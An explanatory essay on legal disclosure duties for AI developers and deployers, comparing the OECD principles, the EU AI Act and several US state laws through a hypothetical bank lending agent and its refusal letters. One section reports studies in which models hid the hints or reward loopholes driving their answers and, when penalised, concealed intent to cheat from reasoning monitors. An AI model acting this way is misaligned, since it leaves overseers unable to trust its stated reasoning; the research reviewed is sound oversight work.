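# Disclosure duties for developers and deployers of AI systems

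## How principles become duties

A disclosure duty requires a named party to give specified information to a specified recipient at a specified time, with a consequence for failure. Food labels and company accounts exist because of such duties. Legislators in the European Union and several US states now write them for artificial intelligence. Some apply to developers, the organisations that build AI models and systems, and others to deployers, the organisations that use those systems in their own work, such as a bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan.

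International principles came before most of these laws. Governments first agreed on such principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now has 38 member countries, most of them rich. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later, and OECD ministers revised the text in May 2024. Under the Recommendation, AI systems should be transparent, people should be able to understand and challenge what a system decides about them, and someone should be able to stop a system that goes wrong. Hardly anyone objects to these principles. It is much harder to settle what a particular company has to write down, for whom and by what date, and the Recommendation leaves nearly all of that open.

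### What the OECD text contains

The Recommendation has five principles for AI systems and five recommendations for government policy. Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, calls on "AI actors" to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". This information should give people a general understanding of AI systems, including what they can and cannot do, and make them aware that they are dealing with one, including at work. Where "feasible and useful", it should also explain in plain terms which data, factors or logic led to an output, so that those affected can understand it. It should also enable people harmed by an output to challenge it.

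Principle 1.4 is about robustness, security and safety. In 2024 ministers added a clause on systems that risk causing undue harm or that behave in undesired ways: there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission them. (To decommission a system is to withdraw it from use permanently and according to a plan.)

On a close reading, principle 1.4 contains no disclosure duty. A company could build an effective off switch, tell nobody outside the company where it is, and still comply. A duty to state who can stop a system appears only when one reads 1.3 and 1.4 together. The OECD invites this reading by calling the principles complementary and asking readers to consider them as a whole. The reading seems fair, because a system's limitations, which 1.3 covers, surely include whether anyone can stop it. But it is an inference, and a company could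 reject it without contradicting the text.

The Recommendation also defines the lifecycle of an AI system as planning and design, collecting and processing data, building or adapting a model, testing, release, operation with monitoring, and retirement. These stages often repeat and need not come in that order, and an operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it runs. If a system goes back to the design stage every few months, a statement that was accurate on release day may be wrong by the next quarter, so there is rarely a single date on which a company must disclose.

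### Seven blanks

To turn Principle 1.3 into a duty, a legislator has to specify seven things it leaves open, and the OECD text gives only a little guidance on each.

1. **Who** must disclose? "AI actors" are all those with an active role in the lifecycle, each "according to their respective roles". Where three companies stand behind one product, that does not settle which of them has to write the statement.
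2. **What** must they disclose? "Meaningful information", for the four purposes above.
3. **To whom?** To "stakeholders", a term that takes in everyone whom an AI system involves or affects, directly or indirectly.
4. **When?** The text has no dates or triggers.
5. **In what form?** Plain and easy to understand, but only for the explanation of outputs.
6. **Checked by whom?** Principle 1.5 calls for records good enough to answer inquiries. It appoints nobody to inquire.
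7. **With what sanction?** None. OECD Recommendations are "not legally binding"; they carry a political expectation that governments will do their best.

The OECD principles are vague because the OECD wanted a standard that dozens of governments could sign and that would still make sense after several generations of technology.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act makes disclosure a specific duty. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the most computationally intensive models. A company that develops such models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates one in the state. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. The company files it with an office in the state's Department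 of Financial Services, which prescribes the form. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported facts change materially. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for every day that a statement is missing or false information remains uncorrected.

Addresses and ownership details are about the least interesting information that a developer holds. The head office of a company with half a billion dollars in revenue is easy to find without a statute, though a list of its owners may be worth having. Legislators can specify addresses exactly, but it is much harder to be exact about a model's known risks or about who can switch a system off, because those facts are uncertain. If the wording of a duty is vague, a company can comply with a vague answer.

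Governments turn the same principle into different duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* compared AI rules across several countries and found that some require a mark on AI output, some require companies to disclose information without being asked, and some give people a right to request it. Even countries that chose the same type of rule differ on the details. Definitions have stayed closer to the OECD's wording. The EU's definition of an AI system, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), follows the OECD's almost word for word.

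### Five laws

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the laws that turn such principles into duties. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, changed several of its dates and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, concerns frontier models, which are the most capable models and which the law identifies by the amount of computation used to train them. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely resemble it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead concerns automated decisions about individual people.

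| Law | Parties covered | Start dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation 2026/1744 | Providers (the EU's term for those who put a system or model on the market), deployers, importers, distributors | General-purpose models: 2 August 2025. Most other rules: 2 August 2026. High-risk uses such as credit scoring: 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products: 2 August 2028 | For most disclosure duties, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
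| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
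| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; published safety framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 | As in New York |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of technology that materially influences decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public services | 1 January 2027 | No sum of its own; the state's consumer protection act allows up to $20,000 per violation |

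California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and nearly the same definition of harm. Their laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A bank wrongly refusing a loan falls far below that level of harm. Colorado's law concerns decisions about individual consumers, regardless of the model's size. Only the EU Act covers both catastrophic risk and individual decisions.

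All three frontier laws require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report, which describes a model's uses and limits. But the civil penalties in the penalty column apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must publish a report but faces no penalty under those clauses if it never does. Its obligation falls short of a disclosure duty by the strict definition at the start of this section, because the seventh blank, the penalty, is empty.

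For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU ceiling would be $1.5 billion. Penalties for several violations can add up in either system. For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99 of the AI Act applies the lower of the two EU limits. It also sets a separate ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for companies that give authorities incorrect or misleading information. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million only since August 2026, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...".

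A maximum penalty also matters less if nobody has the staff to seek it. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's disclosure rules, so a consumer who never receives a required notice cannot sue under the statute. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation cannot be fixed or was knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the state's department of law $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

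The EU's new dates show how much can depend on the fifth blank, the form, which legislators left for engineers to fill. The AI Act originally applied the rules for credit scoring and similar high-risk uses from August 2026. By then, companies were supposed to have harmonised standards, which are technical documents that explain in detail how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The EU gave the missing standards as one reason for delaying the whole set of high-risk duties by sixteen months.

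Several of these laws are weaker versions of earlier bills or statutes. California's governor vetoed a broader bill on frontier models in 2024. A committee analysis for the California Assembly calls its successor, SB 53, "much narrower" and says it relies on transparency to ensure safety and accountability. Colorado went further and repealed its 2024 AI Act weeks before it would have taken effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the repeal removed required risk programmes and impact assessments, along with a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The notices and limited consumer rights that replaced them start in January 2027 unless a lawsuit that was pending in May delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). New York kept its disclosure duties but cut its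 maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois, by contrast, added a stronger requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies its law as the first in the country to require independent yearly audits of large AI developers.

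Disclosure often replaces other regulation instead of adding to it, so it has to meet a higher standard. A notice that works well enough alongside a duty of care may be a poor substitute for one.

### A lending agent and the three companies behind it

A hypothetical example makes the duties easier to compare. A bank in the EU offers personal loans through a lending agent, an AI system that handles applications. The agent decides on loans of up to 5,000 euros on its own and passes larger ones to the bank's staff. The bank bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on a frontier model from a third company, the model developer.

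Under the AI Act, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and the bank is a deployer. The Act also counts an organisation as a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The bank would therefore have been the provider if it had commissioned the agent and run it under its own brand.

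The three companies know different things. The model developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and when it plans to withdraw the model. The software firm knows which instructions and data sources it gave the agent, and how the agent performed on trial applications. The bank knows its customers, the 5,000-euro limit and the complaints. If the agent refuses an applicant 3,000 euros, the applicant sees one letter from the bank and may never learn that the other two companies were involved.

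Lawmakers have to decide what information companies must pass along such a chain. If the bank also lent in Colorado, it would have to tell a refused applicant how to request the names of the system and its developer, and the kinds and sources of data used in the decision, but only to the extent that the developer had given the bank the necessary information. A company that makes a component, such as the underlying model, is not a developer under Colorado's law if someone builds the component into a decision system without the company's actual knowledge. Information can therefore fail to reach the applicant even if every company complies with the law.

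The disclosure file for this agent has seven entries: notice of AI involvement with reasons for decisions, the degree of autonomy, known risks, safety measures, the power to override, retirement, and later changes. The next seven sections each present two drafts of one entry, first in the vague wording a cautious company might prefer and then in usable wording.

### Who needs to know what

The lending agent shows why transparency, explainability and disclosure should not be used as synonyms, though they often are. *Transparency* means making facts about a system and its use available to people outside the organisation that runs it. *Explainability* means being able to say why a system produced a particular output, in terms a person can use. The bank could be very transparent, publishing its refusal rates, its error rates and a description of the training data, while nobody at any of the three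 companies could say why the agent turned down this applicant. Conversely, a bank that scores applicants with a simple points table can explain every decision fully and still keep the table secret. *Disclosure* means giving a fact to someone. Of the three, it is the easiest for a statute to require, because an authority can establish whether the company did it.

A disclosure is meaningful if it is true, its recipient can understand it, and it can change what the recipient does. Whether it meets this test depends on the recipient, and the lending agent's disclosures have five kinds of recipient.

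Users are the people who work with the agent directly, such as a loan officer who takes over a large application from it. They need to know when to distrust its work. The deployer, in this case the bank, needs to know the agent's limits before signing the contract and again whenever they change. Affected persons are those the agent makes decisions about, whether or not they use it, such as a husband whose income counts towards his wife's application. They need reasons and a way to object. Regulators need evidence detailed enough to test a company's claims, and much of this evidence is unsuitable for publication. The public, in practice journalists, researchers, advocacy groups and competitors, needs information about how the system treats people in general.

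One document will seldom serve all five. California requires transparency reports to be posted on a website for anyone to read. A bank's purchasing department might learn something from them, but the refused applicant will find nothing there about the refusal.

### The argument for compulsion

Companies already publish a good deal voluntarily, and a badly designed disclosure duty produces documents that nobody reads. The case for requiring disclosure by law rests on six premises.

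1. Recipients need certain facts about AI systems.
2. Developers and deployers have those facts or can get them.
3. They will not reliably share them unasked.
4. Recipients can use the facts once they have them.
5. Someone can check whether the statements are true.
6. The gain outweighs the cost to trade secrets, to security and to free speech.

All six premises have to hold separately for each fact and each recipient. Seven entries in the lending agent's file and five kinds of recipient make thirty-five possible duties, and the argument is unlikely to succeed for every one. The following sections test the premises against what laws require, what companies have published, and what readers and auditors can do with that information.

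The first premise is easy to accept too quickly, because people may be curious about information they don't need. An applicant who learns that the agent used an outdated salary figure can send a payslip to correct it. The same applicant can't do anything with the amount of computation that went into the model, but a regulator can use that figure to decide which law applies.

The doubtful words in the second premise are "can get them". Some facts come to light only if a company pays to investigate, such as whether the agent refuses older applicants more often than their finances justify. A duty that covers only known risks gives a company a reason not to look for others. A duty to investigate removes that reason, but it can be unrealistic for a small software firm that can't inspect the inside of another company's frontier model.

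The California Legislature wrote the third premise into SB 53 as a formal finding. It accepted that major developers already publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks, but found that "not all developers" report consistently and sufficiently. New York's finding is nearly identical, but it adds less support than a second legislature's agreement might suggest, because it largely copies California's text and neither statute gives data for the claim. A reasonable counterargument is that developers with good test results have every reason to publish them, so buyers learn to treat silence as a bad sign, and soon only developers with the worst results stay quiet. But this works only if buyers know which results to expect and can tell honest figures from flattering ones. A large bank might manage that when it buys a lending agent, but the loan applicant is not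 buying the agent and has no such leverage.

The fourth and fifth premises conflict, because a short plain statement is easy to use but hard to check, while a full technical file is easier to check but few people outside the industry can read it. Laws can resolve this by requiring different documents for different recipients, as long as someone makes sure that the short one agrees with the long one. Failure of the fifth premise is probably more dangerous, because an unread statement wastes effort, but an unchecked one can lead people to trust a company that doesn't deserve it.

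The sixth premise varies most with the fact being disclosed. The bank loses very little by telling a refused applicant that the reason was a missed payment in March. If the bank published the exact weight of every factor, some applicants would arrange their accounts to suit the formula, and competitors could copy it. A detailed account of how the software firm stops people from manipulating the agent would help both a supervisor and a fraudster.

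## Notice that AI is involved, and explanations of its decisions

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know whether a machine made the decision and why it went against them. The bank can answer the first question in one sentence, but the second is much harder, partly because the people who run the system may not know why it refused that person.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

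Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn, at the latest when the interaction begins, that they are dealing with AI. In the lending example, this duty falls on the software firm, not the bank. The Act exempts certain systems used against crime, and cases where the involvement of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person.

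The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) limit the exception for obvious cases to situations where there is "almost no doubt left" about what the person is dealing with. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not, even though most people have heard of chatbots. By this standard, a trained loan officer needs no notice but an applicant does. The Commission also says that a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", or a general statement that a website's services use AI is not enough on its own. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but financial advice and complaints handling are likely to need reminders.

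Agents can also contact people who never chose to use them. For example, the lending agent might phone an applicant's employer to confirm a salary. Under the guidelines, the agent should tell the payroll clerk that it is an AI system and that it is acting for the bank. If the software firm cannot predict whom the agent will contact, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The duty does not cover exchanges purely between machines. Naming the bank is a sensible requirement because the clerk has to decide whether to release salary data. But Article 50(1) requires only notice that a person is interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines are not binding, so a provider could challenge that requirement in court.

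Article 50(1) also applies only if the AI system interacts with people. If applicants fill in an ordinary web form and later receive a letter, the lending agent may never interact with them in the Commission's sense, even though it decides whether they get the loan. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much of this gap, because it requires companies to tell people about fully automated decisions when collecting their data. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require the bank, as the deployer of a high-risk system, to tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

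A person may know whom an agent acts for but not who profits from its choices. Suppose the applicant uses a personal shopping agent to find a loan, and the bank pays the company behind the agent for each borrower it refers. The agent can truthfully say that it acts for the applicant without mentioning the fee. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a legal duty of loyalty for the developers and deployers of such agents, starting in sectors such as health care and finance. These companies would have to disclose referral fees and similar ties, and they could not steer users towards partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need users' consent to use their data for anything beyond the task, and again before certain high-stakes actions.

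They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because users cannot see the options an agent passed over and may have let it act without asking them. This seems right for an agent that signs a contract before its user has read anything. It is less clear how common the problem is, because the brief cites companies' incentives, such as Amazon's interest in keeping shoppers inside its own app, but no measurements of how often agents steer people. The proposal would not cover the bank's lending agent because that agent acts for the bank, so an applicant cannot expect loyalty from it but can demand reasons for its decision.

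### What the law counts as an explanation

"The agent considers income, existing debts and payment history" describes how the system works in general and is true of every application. "The agent refused this application mainly because of a missed payment in March" explains one decision. A bank choosing a system needs the general description, but an applicant whose file contains a mistake needs the specific reason, because the general description would be the same with or without the mistake.

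Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR guarantees people an explanation of a particular decision or only of how the system works in general. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that this covered only the system's general workings.

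The EU Court of Justice went further in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator had refused the contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although the customer's credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand her score, according to the legal site datenrecht.ch. It remained unclear what a sufficient explanation would contain, and another Austrian court eventually referred that question to the EU court.

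The Court held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, and how (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Neither handing over an algorithm nor describing every computational step meets this standard, and a system's complexity does not excuse the company from giving an explanation. The Court suggested that a company could state how far different personal data would have changed the result. It tied these requirements to the person's right to challenge the decision, so even an accurate explanation fails if it gives the person nothing to challenge. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

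This right applies only if the applicant asks for the explanation and the decision is fully automated. The second condition is not clear-cut, because in an earlier case, from 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where a lender draws strongly on it. If the bank's loan officers confirm nearly every refusal that the agent recommends on larger loans, the bank may therefore owe those applicants the same explanation, despite its 5,000-euro limit.

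Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Someone badly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the role a high-risk system played in it. A customer refused a 20,000-euro loan could ask whether the loan officer had followed the agent's recommendation. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. Applicants probably cannot rely on it until December 2027.

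American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot just say that the applicant missed a qualifying score. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if it might puzzle the applicant. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

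But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. Under the commentary, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. An applicant who reads only "income" knows which figure to check but not how far it fell short. The commentary is more useful on decisions that combine a score with human judgment, because the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an application passed the agent's scoring and a loan officer then refused it, the letter would need to give the officer's reasons.

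In a 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that lenders could not excuse themselves by arguing that their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand, as the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. A second circular, in 2023, added that lenders could not pick reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist if those reasons did not reflect the real one, according to ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023). The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the CFPB's interpretation but left the duty in place, so a lender that cannot tell which factors its model used still cannot give the reasons that Regulation B requires.

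It is unclear whether the guidance has returned. Liput (2026) reported in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in a mortgage trade magazine, that the CFPB had issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May. Its number and contents closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so this may well be a mistake, and lenders should not rely on it without seeing the document. A separate amendment to Regulation B, which took effect in July 2026, removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results even if they were unintended. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. American applicants still get reasons when they are refused, but one applicant's reasons are poor evidence of a pattern across thousands of applicants.

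Colorado's law will require deployers to give two notices. The first is due before they use an automated system that materially influences a decision, and a prominent public notice or link is enough. The second is due within 30 days of an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or much worse terms, and must describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. The person can then have factual errors corrected and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply defer to the system, as Davis Wright Tremaine note. Lenders that must already send a notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act may be able to adapt it instead of sending another.

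The statute left the state's attorney general to set the exact content of the second notice by rule. Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Borrowers may therefore be entitled to an explanation long after the bank has paid out the loan.

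### Finding the reason: attribution and counterfactuals

All these laws rely on the lender being able to find out why its system refused someone. How hard this is depends on how the software firm built the agent. Suppose the language model only collects the documents, and a simple scorecard makes the decision. Every applicant starts with 30 points. The scorecard adds 2 points for every 100 euros of monthly income. It subtracts 4 points for every 100 euros of existing monthly loan repayments and 8 points for each payment missed in the past year. The lender approves anyone with at least 56 points.

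An applicant for a 3,000-euro loan earns 2,100 euros a month, repays 350 euros a month on other loans and has missed one payment. Her score is 30 + 42 − 14 − 8 = 50, so the bank refuses her.

*Feature attribution* divides a result among the factors behind it by comparing the applicant with a reference group. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender choosing the reasons for a refusal letter can use either applicants who only just passed or all applicants as that group. The comparison below uses invented averages for this bank.

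| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Her gap | Average, all applicants | Her gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 42 | 44 | −2 | 52 | −10 |
| Existing repayments | −14 | −14 | 0 | −12 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −8 | −3 | −5 | −4 | −4 |
| Total, with the 30 starting points | 50 | 57 | −7 | 66 | −16 |

Her main problem is the missed payment if the bank compares her with people who narrowly passed, but her income if it compares her with all applicants. Both calculations are correct and the commentary allows either method, so the bank could choose whichever reason it would rather defend. People who narrowly passed seem the better comparison for a refusal letter, because the applicant wants to know what kept her from passing.

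Simple subtraction works only if the factors add up independently. For more complicated models, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes a method based on Shapley values, from game theory. The method starts from the reference values, switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose the scorecard took off 6 extra points only when a low income and a missed payment occurred together. Whichever factor was switched second would be assigned all 6, so each would get 3 on average. Yet the applicant would regain all 6 by fixing either one, so the attribution is a poor guide to what she should do, even though it divides the penalty fairly.

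Attribution tools can also misidentify the factors behind a model's decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues tested two popular tools that feed a model many artificial variations of a record, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers built models that based their decisions on race for real records and on a harmless factor for records that looked artificial. The tools often ranked the harmless factor first. Only a dishonest developer would build such a model, but regulators have to allow for that possibility.

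Even an explanation that correctly identifies a factor in a decision may not reveal what that factor stands for. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). For example, a bank might accurately report that it scored "length of employment", even if that factor mainly disadvantages young applicants or mothers who took time off.

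A *counterfactual* describes a change that would have reversed the decision. With 300 euros more income, the applicant would have scored 56 points and received the loan. She would also have scored 56 with repayments of 200 euros instead of 350, or 58 without the missed payment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) because such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time without a description of the whole model. The EU Court also suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

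Counterfactuals need no reference group, but the bank still has to choose which ones to give. It could truthfully tell the applicant only about her income, which she may be unable to raise, and leave out the missed payment, which may be an error in her file. A counterfactual also holds only if everything else stays the same, and only for the version of the system that made the decision. It also reveals a little of the formula, since a competitor could work out from the figures above that one euro of repayments counts as much as two euros of income.

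If the language model weighs the file itself, the bank has no scorecard to examine, but it can still run the application again with one figure changed. It would have to do so many times, because language models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the agent approves 3 of 100 runs at an income of 2,100 euros and 96 of 100 at 2,400 euros. The bank can then say with some confidence that the applicant would have been approved at the higher income. If the agent approves 40 of 100 runs on the unchanged file, an honest explanation has to include chance, and the bank should not let the agent decide alone.

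### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the decision

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it decides, but this text is another output of the model and can leave out a factor that changed the decision. A bank might be tempted to paste it into the letter because it is fluent and refers to the applicant's own file.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation gives the real cause of its answer by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested two models of that time this way in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they showed the models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions too, and justified it on other grounds. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported answers biased by planted causes,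 and only one mentioned the cause.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested whether models trained to reason at length mention the hints that influence their answers. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another hid the answer in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

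In a further experiment, the Anthropic researchers trained a model in six settings where a loophole earned it a high reward. The model learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the loophole less than 2% of the time.

These models are now old, and answering a question with a planted hint differs from assessing a loan application. A hiring experiment is closer to that kind of decision. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), had language models screen job candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. When realistic details about the employer were added, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. Someone reading a single explanation would not have noticed the difference,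 but could have measured it by changing the name and running the résumé again many times.

There is also evidence in favour of written reasoning. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that a model needs to solve a problem from reasoning that merely justifies an answer. When a task was too hard to do without intermediate steps, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing. This finding offers little reassurance about small loans, because a capable model can judge a 3,000-euro application from a handful of figures without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may well be mere justification.

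A company can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable by trying to improve it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) by penalising a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model went on cheating but mostly hid its intention to do so. The researchers advised developers against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

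Google later made a similar mistake. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

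Neither case involved loans, but a bank could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose the bank's lawyers see that the agent's reasoning mentions an applicant's postcode, and they ask the software firm to train the agent until its reasoning no longer does so. The agent might still use the postcode without mentioning it. In that case, the bank's letters would look better, but the bank would have lost its best warning that postcodes were affecting decisions.

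Written reasoning is still useful as a source of guesses about why an agent made a decision. If the agent writes that it refused the applicant because of the missed payment, the bank can remove that payment from the file and run the application again. If the agent still refuses, the missed payment cannot be the whole explanation, and the letter should not present it that way.

### Whether a contestable reason is enough

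One could object that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. A loan officer who refuses someone may also have decided on instinct and found the reasons afterwards. We ask only for reasons that the bank is prepared to defend, and let the applicant dispute them. On this view, a stated reason is useful because it commits the bank to a position. If the bank cites a low income, the applicant can prove that her income is higher, argue that the threshold is unreasonable, or point to someone who earned less and got the loan.

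This argument has considerable merit. The EU Court linked the explanation to the right to contest the decision, and an applicant gains little from a perfect causal account that she can't use. But the argument works only if the bank is bound by the reason it gives. Suppose the agent refused her because of her postcode, but the letter gives her income as the reason. She sends a new payslip, the agent refuses her again, and the next letter cites her repayments. She has answered the first reason but still has no loan, and she never had a chance to contest the use of her postcode. In any case, the law does not allow the bank to substitute another reason for the real one, since the EU standard concerns principles "actually applied" and the American one factors "actually considered or scored".

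A bank can largely meet the objection by telling the applicant that an income of 2,400 euros would have been enough, and promising to grant the loan if she proves that she earned that much. She can then hold the bank to its statement without relying on a theory of how the agent works. The promise would also stop the bank from inventing a new reason each time she disproves the last one. It would not reveal whether the agent treats some neighbourhoods worse than others, which requires comparing many applications.

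### The refusal letter

A cautious bank might write this:

> Thank you for your application. We use a range of tools, which may include AI, to help us lend responsibly. After carefully considering all relevant factors, we are unable to offer you a loan at this time. Our privacy policy explains how we use your data.

Every sentence could be true, and the bank could send the same letter to everyone it refuses. The applicant does not learn whether AI was involved, which figures counted or what she could do about it. A usable letter is longer:

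> Dear Ms Berger,
>
> On 4 November you asked to borrow 3,000 euros. We have refused. An AI system, our lending agent, made this decision. No member of staff took part.
>
> The main reasons were a missed payment and your income. The agent used these figures:
>
> - monthly income after tax: 2,100 euros, from your payslip for August
> - monthly repayments on other loans: 350 euros, from the credit register
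> - missed payments in the past year: one, in March, from the credit register
>
> You would have got the loan with any one of these changes, if the other figures had stayed the same:
>
> - a monthly income of 2,400 euros
> - monthly repayments of 200 euros
> - no missed payment
>
> We checked this by running your application again with each change.
>
> If one of our figures was wrong on 4 November, you can send us proof by 15 January. If the correct figure meets one of the three conditions above, we will grant the loan on the terms you applied for.
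>
> You can also ask a loan officer to look at your application, even if our figures are right. You can tell the officer anything that the figures leave out, such as why you missed the payment. The officer can overrule the agent and will reply within 14 days.
>
> To send proof, request a review by a loan officer or ask how the agent used your data, you can call or write to Jonas Weber in our lending team. His details are below. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

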